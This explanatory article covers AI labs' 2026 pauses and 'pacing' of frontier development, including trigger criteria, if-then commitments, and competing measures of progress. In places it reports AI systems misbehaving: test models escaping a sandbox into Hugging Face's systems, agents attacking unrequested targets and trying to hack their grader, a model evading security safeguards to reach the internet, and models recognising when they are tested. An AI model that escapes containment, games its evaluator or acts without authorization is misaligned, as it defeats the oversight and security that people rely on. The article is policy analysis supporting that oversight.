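# When AI labs should pause to reassess safety: setting and enforcing criteria during rapid progress

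## What a pause to reassess is, and how AI labs came to use one

In AI development, a pause to reassess is a temporary stop to a specified activity while people check whether the safety measures are good enough for it to continue. The activity can be training a new model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to customers. Such pauses mostly concern the frontier labs, the small group of companies that build the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta.

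For several years, outsiders asked AI labs to pause, without success. The most famous request, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own training for a time, and their chief executives began to argue for limits on how fast the whole industry should move. They worry that models could improve faster than labs can align them (get them to behave as their makers intend), secure the computers they run on, and build systems to monitor them. A lab would then be running a model it could no longer vouch for.

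### Where the work can stop

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and picks up most of its general abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A lab that stops before pretraining has no new model yet for anyone to steal, misuse or lose control of. Anthropic paused at this point in 2026, moving the start of its next large run from November to January at the earliest.

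The model then goes through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for the outcomes the developer wants. Many of those tasks now involve running code or using other software tools, so the model acts on real computers before its training is finished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the largest of these training runs among the company's riskiest work, because they combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Testing carries a similar danger. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and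 code.

Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff start using the model in their work, whether or not customers ever get access to it. They use it to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Release is the last step, and it can be gradual. A lab may start with a few selected partners and open the model to everyone later.

Developers put safeguards at several of these points so that the failure of one does less harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A pause has to cover the stage where the danger arises, because keeping a model from the public doesn't stop it from breaking out during a test.

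### Recursive self-improvement

Internal deployment matters more than it used to because staff now use a model to write code and run experiments that go into its successor. The successor is better at the same work, so the next round goes faster or further. Lermen (2026), who has tried to measure this loop, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better ones.

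People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for two different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applies it to the partial loop, in which AI does a growing share of the research while humans direct it, and says that this "is starting to happen" across the industry. Three months earlier, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used it only for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. They wrote that AI had not reached this full form.

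How much the partial loop speeds up the work depends on how much is left for humans to do. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI takes over 80% of the work and finishes it instantly, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only five times faster. Anthropic met a version of this limit when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it. In the full loop, humans do none of the work, and the speed depends on the supply of computing power and the efficiency of the methods.

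The labs' figures suggest a partial loop that is already large. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI estimated in mid-August that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) These figures mostly measure effort and output, and none shows how much faster the models themselves are improving.

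Humans still contribute mainly judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing its models only the work up to that point and asking what they would do. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But these were moments when the human had room to improve. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20% of the time, so the models are still some way from being able to run the research alone.

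Specialists disagree about where this leads. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research. Some participants saw automation as a possible source of extreme risk, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Developments over the following year have made the second view harder to hold, at least about how much work AI does. Favaro and Clark describe the danger that worries safety researchers most, which is that small faults in today's models could compound as each generation builds the next, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

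### Pause, pacing, release hold and ban

A pause temporarily stops a specified activity. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. For example, Anthropic adopted a waiting period in November 2026 that *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already going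 65 miles per hour (relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

A release hold keeps a finished model from customers. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's account that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Such a hold can leave the self-improvement loop running. In March, during the hold, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about the preview version of Mythos, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with it as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

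Unlike a pause, a permanent ban has no end date. The closest prominent example is a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would not end merely because time had passed, but the signatories would lift it if the work had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

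The labels are partly a matter of politics. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes "pacing" as the milder term and notes that the companies have settled on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also confirms that his company has delayed its next pretraining run. He is rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole, which is a much bigger step than delaying one run at one company. Which activity stops, and for how long, is therefore a safer guide than the label.

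### From the 2023 letter to the slowdowns of 2026

The open letter of 22 March 2023 called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said that they did not want to halt AI research in general or products already on the market.

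More than 30,000 people signed the letter (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*), but the pause did not happen. Some of the opposition came from critics of the industry. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and overlooked the misuse of AI already under way (The Indian Express). Others feared that a pause would harm innovation, or expected it to give the advantage to whoever kept working. Amodei argued in 2026 that the labs could not have used the time well. The models of 2023, he said, were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught little about how stronger models might fail. He now thinks current models offer plenty to study.

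The letter did have an effect on the public argument. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The labs' own policies moved more slowly, and for a while they moved backwards:

- 2023: Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, and set limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework (a company's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards); OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework.
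- February 2026: Anthropic withdrew the promise, saying that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said it expected to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same.
- Early July 2026: Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).
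- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.
- 1 September 2026: Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some of its training after incidents of its own, and had resumed most of it.
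- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- September 2026: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, and OpenAI proposed that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

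### What a rule for pausing has to settle

The companies decided on these stops themselves, usually after something had gone wrong. A rule would have to work without that discretion. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Someone drafting the rule has to make six decisions: what to measure, what threshold to set, who judges whether a lab has crossed it, what work stops, what allows that work to restart, and who enforces the rule.

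The 2023 letter calling for a pause left its criteria open to interpretation. It applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no test for power. Nine days later, the organisers referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different criterion because a smaller model can be more capable. The threshold was based on the best model of the day rather than on any particular danger. The signatories wanted outside experts to audit the safety protocols, but they named nobody to decide whether a given training run fell within the pause.

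The letter was fairly clear that only training above the threshold should stop. Its terms for restarting were looser. It set a minimum of six months and called for protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the signatories did not say whether a lab could resume if the six months ended before those protocols were in place. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but no government did. Anthropic enforced its pretraining delay itself. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the training run's original start date or will see the new one.

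## Why decide on the criteria before progress speeds up

A lab could leave these six decisions until it has a worrying model, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did in 2026. It would know more about the danger by then. People who want labs to commit earlier give four reasons. Money and rivalry distort last-minute decisions. Testing takes time, and faster progress leaves less of it. People who disagree about the risk today may still agree on what would count as evidence of it. Outsiders can tell that a company has broken a rule only if the company has stated it.

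### If-then commitments

Most proposals for committing in advance are if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay its work if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

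Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make them. He first defines a "tripwire", the capability that brings the rule into force. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

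Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Without that protection, the limits on access would do little, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this will mean pausing further development when the developer sees warning signs that the tripwire is near.

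OpenAI's framework at the time had a similar structure. The company scored each model's risk with safeguards in place. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if the score was "high" or below.

Writing such a rule takes detailed work, because someone has to decide what counts as a "substantial chance" and which tests would reveal it. Karnofsky says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics. In mid-2024 the best models probably lacked the capability in his example, so companies could discuss the safeguards before anyone had to put them in place.

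### Deciding under commercial pressure

A lab that stops work risks revenue and may lose its place to a competitor. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race when he wrote this. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Even an honest executive in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that the latest model is safe enough. If the company wrote the rule a year or two earlier, before anyone knew which model it would stop or what the company would lose by stopping, that incentive had less influence on the rule.

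But the pressure then shifts to deciding whether a model has met the trigger. If declaring a threshold crossed obliges a company to do something expensive, its staff have a reason to find that the model falls just short. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, describes some "wrong incentives" that the company's earlier thresholds produced.

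A company can also change the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next capability level. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In effect, a pause depended mostly on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came. The worry about commercial pressure is well founded, but it is a much stronger argument for rules that someone outside the lab applies and the lab can't rewrite alone than for voluntary promises.

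### Faster progress shortens every review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its updated 2026 estimates show them growing about tenfold a year, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, which works out to one doubling about every 3.6 months.

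If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a review that lasts t months. For a three-month review, 2^(3/3.6) is about 1.8, while 2^(3/7) is about 1.35. The table adds two other lengths. Eleven weeks is the time METR spent on a real review at Anthropic, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

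| Length of review | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 1.28-fold | 1.63-fold |
| 3 months | 1.35-fold | 1.78-fold |
| 6 months | 1.81-fold | 3.17-fold |

To see no more growth than a three-month review used to allow, evaluators would now have to finish in a little under seven weeks.

The estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put growth over three months between about 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error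 that affects all models equally would not change the growth estimate, which uses only the ratio between the horizons at two dates. The doubling time could still be off if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The calculation also assumes that development continues during the review. If the lab stops the work in question, the findings stay current while the evaluators write them up, which is a good reason to combine a review with a pause. A model with a time horizon 1.8 times as long also isn't necessarily 1.8 times as dangerous.

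Labs used to get some of this time without planning for it. Building a model took people months, and researchers used that time to examine the previous one, design better tests and strengthen their defences. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, argues that AI-driven research removes these buffers and that the industry should create artificial ones. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build in the next stage will be safe. AI can also do some of that safety research, so faster progress shortens the useful time a little less than the table suggests.

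All this strongly supports preparing early. Evaluators need access and working tests before a dangerous model exists, and laws take even longer, as Amodei acknowledges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The same reasons give weaker support to a binding rule, because a lab could build this capacity and still keep the decision to pause to itself.

### Agreeing on the evidence before it arrives

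People with very different expectations of AI can agree on an if-then commitment without resolving their disagreement. Someone who is sure AI will never help a novice build a weapon gives up nothing by promising to stop if it does. Karnofsky hoped this would produce a much broader consensus than any call for an immediate stop, and in *We're Not Ready* (2023) he presented conditional policies as a compromise between people with different views.

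The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* tests this hope with a thought experiment. Suppose people had written triggers in 2020. They might well have agreed to pause if an AI behaved in a way that looked deceptive, or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the labs kept going. No lab broke a commitment, since nobody signed one in 2020, but the example is a reason to doubt that people will treat the evidence as decisive when it comes unless they have written down both the test and the consequence. It also counts against drafting too early, because "looks deceptive" is a vague standard that could have stopped work on models too weak to harm anyone.

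The hoped-for consensus did not turn into law either. By early 2026, Karnofsky judged that there was far less political will than he had hoped for slowing AI as much as safety required, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now looked untenable. He thought this lack of will was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. A critic in the same discussion disagreed, saying that politicians had shown less interest in conditional rules than in direct limits on AI.

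### Promises that outsiders can quote

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause. His letter, which thezvi reproduces, argued that the time had come to act on the companies' own commitments. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta had said it would stop developing an AI that reached a critical level of risk it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at a critical capability level until strong safeguards were in place.

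OpenAI had invoked its critical threshold a few days earlier, for GPT-6 Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but by thezvi's account it had no interest in an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release the model soon. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer covered Astra, which then went to a limited set of users. So the written threshold had some effect and gave outsiders a standard to judge the response by, but OpenAI still decided for itself when its safeguards were strong enough.

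Anthropic's case was worse for the idea of setting criteria in advance. The publicity embarrassed the company but didn't change its decision to withdraw a promise. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Still, critics could see exactly which promise the company had withdrawn. When a lab improvises a pause, outsiders have no stated length or condition to compare it with.

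### The case against committing early

Early drafters know little about the systems their rules will govern. Karnofsky says that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed with a prediction that only the details would change. The 2023 letter, for example, set its limit at GPT-4, and newer models soon made that limit look arbitrary. Anthropic's critics accept that policies need revising, but they had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, and it removed the obligation to pause instead. Drafters can make thresholds fairly easy to revise and the obligation to pause much harder to remove.

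A fixed rule may also force a pause that achieves nothing, because the test might be wrong or the danger might come mainly from a competitor that carries on. For the second case, Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggests an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitments if a rival that doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. This avoids a pointless pause, but in a close race nearly every company could invoke the clause.

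Some pauses could make things worse. If chips and training methods keep improving while large training runs are on hold, the first run afterwards may produce a bigger jump in capability than any the pause prevented. Researchers call this an overhang. Karnofsky guessed in 2023, without much confidence, that some forms of pause would be bad on balance, though he supported conditional ones. The overhang is a serious objection to pausing only the largest training runs. It is a weaker objection when researchers use the pause to fix a specific fault that would otherwise carry over into the next model.

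### What would a lab do with the time?

Amodei explains that he opposed slowing down in 2023 but supported it in September 2026 mainly because models had become capable enough for useful alignment research. He writes that studying alignment on the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the labs used it to advance alignment. He would also use the time to run the labs' operations more carefully and to do more interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

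Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI began to advance much faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

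His argument about 2023 is convincing for laboratory research, but a pause has other uses, such as setting up independent evaluators, writing rules and finding out whether companies can stop together. In the discussion of Anthropic's policy, one critic of the company agreed that a short pause in recent years would have achieved little on its own, but would still have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely. The critic would have chosen to halt at roughly the capabilities they expect in early 2027, which is surprisingly close to Amodei's timing.

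Other critics want to go further. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, argued in August 2026 that the danger had made it irrational for anyone at a frontier lab to keep working on capabilities. He said a lab should stop even if it has to stop alone, because that makes it easier for others to follow, but added that this conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz didn't agree yet but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori had already responded to an earlier Amodei essay on behalf of ControlAI, a campaign group. He said that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and that rules on deployment wouldn't be enough.

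Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full stop: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it's possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes safe development is possible nor how he would find out that he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it. The answer would show whether rivalry is the obstacle or Amodei's other two reasons are enough by themselves. As it stands, the promise to stop is an if-then commitment that depends on a change in one company's beliefs, which nobody outside the company can test for.

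### Conditional and unconditional pauses

The 2023 letter called for an unconditional pause, in which labs would stop immediately whatever tests of their models showed. A conditional pause starts only when a model meets a trigger, and ends when the developer has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei's plan includes such a rule, although he avoids the word "pause". CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes his proposal for checkpoints tied to capabilities. For example, a model that can escape from common containment measures would need certification before its developer could take the next step.

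A conditional pause comes later, when researchers have stronger models to study and people can see more evidence. It's also easier to agree to, since nobody has to give up current work. The main advantage of an unconditional pause is that it needs no test. It's simple to explain, and a company has less room to argue that the rule doesn't apply to its model.

Waiting also becomes riskier as AI speeds up research. *AI Breakout Time*, a blog post proposing an enforceable pause, argues that if each model helps to build the next, going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. The higher the threshold for a pause, the less time remains before someone who ignores the pause reaches the dangerous level. A rule that triggers a pause at a threshold therefore needs a wider safety margin than it would if progress were steady.

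On balance, the conditional form is better if the tests work. It requires a lab to stop only when there is evidence of danger, and it can specify what would allow work to resume, which the 2023 letter left unclear. But models are becoming harder to test. By August 2026, according to Hammond, METR could no longer evaluate how well models work on their own on tasks longer than about 13 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A conditional rule therefore has to specify what happens when evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the line. Letting work continue by default would reward a lab for having poor tests, so the safer rule is to treat the model as if it had crossed.

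## Choosing a measure of the pace of progress

A rule that slows or stops work when AI improves too fast needs a way to measure the speed. Labs and evaluators have proposed six main measures. Training compute and pretraining loss describe how a lab built a model. Capability indices and time horizons describe what the finished model can do. The share of research done by AI and staff reports of their own productivity describe the lab itself. The six measures differ in how early they are available, how easily a lab could manipulate them, and how closely they track the danger.

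### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For pretraining, analysts estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, and got about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Analysts can also estimate compute by multiplying chip-hours by the speed the chips actually reach. A lab knows both figures roughly in advance, so it can calculate compute before a training run starts, which is earlier than any of the other measures is available.

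Governments built rules on compute for this reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that governments largely assumed bigger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI. That assumption was already failing. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

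According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Some much more capable models therefore took much less compute to train, and a cap on compute would not have detected the improvement.

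Outsiders also struggle to estimate compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of ten. Even a lab with complete records has to decide what to include. Epoch AI gives the example of a larger model that generates training data for a smaller one. If the larger model's compute doesn't count, a lab can stay under a limit by shifting work to the larger model.

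### Pretraining loss

At each point in a text, a pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over text that the lab kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

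In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models on its own code, going back to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

The improvement was very uneven. thezvi observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new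 one.

OpenAI attributes the steeper fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, so the fall doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up the research. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Thezvi doubts that this explains the fall but doesn't rule it out.

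Comparing labs is even harder, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens averaging four bytes of text, and another's has a loss of 0.95 with tokens averaging five. Dividing each loss by ln(2) and then by the bytes per token gives 0.289 bits per byte for the first model and 0.274 for the second, so the second is better. Its loss per token is higher only because each token covers more text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that labs may need to report bits per byte. Microsoft had just published a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which was directly comparable with OpenAI's figures only because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and OpenAI had let Microsoft use the same test text.

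Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. There is a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models get close to it. Progress could then look slower on a chart of loss even though it mattered more.

### Capability indices

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. Averaging the percentages wouldn't work, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Index-makers use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. For a mathematics index that it built this way, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

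P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. With a_j set to 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, and two units above gives 88%.

A hypothetical example shows how this puts different tests on one scale. Model A takes only an easy test and scores 50%. Model C takes only a hard test and scores 73%. Model B takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and every a_j at 1, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B's score of 27% means the hard test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. C's score of 73% means C's ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A, though they have no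 test in common.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from a mixture of internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. The two versions agree fairly well. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index and 149 on Anthropic's.

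Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI also found that, from September 2024 onwards, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6.

Its April 2026 report checked four measures and found clear acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML, showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and labs have trained hardest, so part of the acceleration may be limited to those subjects.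 A lab could also raise its score by training for the benchmarks in the index, or by choosing which benchmarks go into its own version, so it would be better for outsiders to choose the benchmarks and keep some of the questions private.

### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal, arguing that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining and that loss will stay informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy. He worries most that AI will take over research into pretraining methods, a field where people have repeatedly missed simple ideas for years. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model with a loss of 0.76 suddenly began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Thezvi objects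 that the timing doesn't show that lower loss caused the mathematical results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once.

Under the proposal, labs would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

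Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, because each lab tests on its own code.

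Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
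| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that gap is roughly nine months of progress.

He also expects labs to game the number. They could lower or raise it by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. If they had to limit pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. According to IT之家, he supports the claim that larger pretrained models behave better with automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, which fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that models increasingly recognise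 when someone is testing them, which makes those scores harder to interpret.

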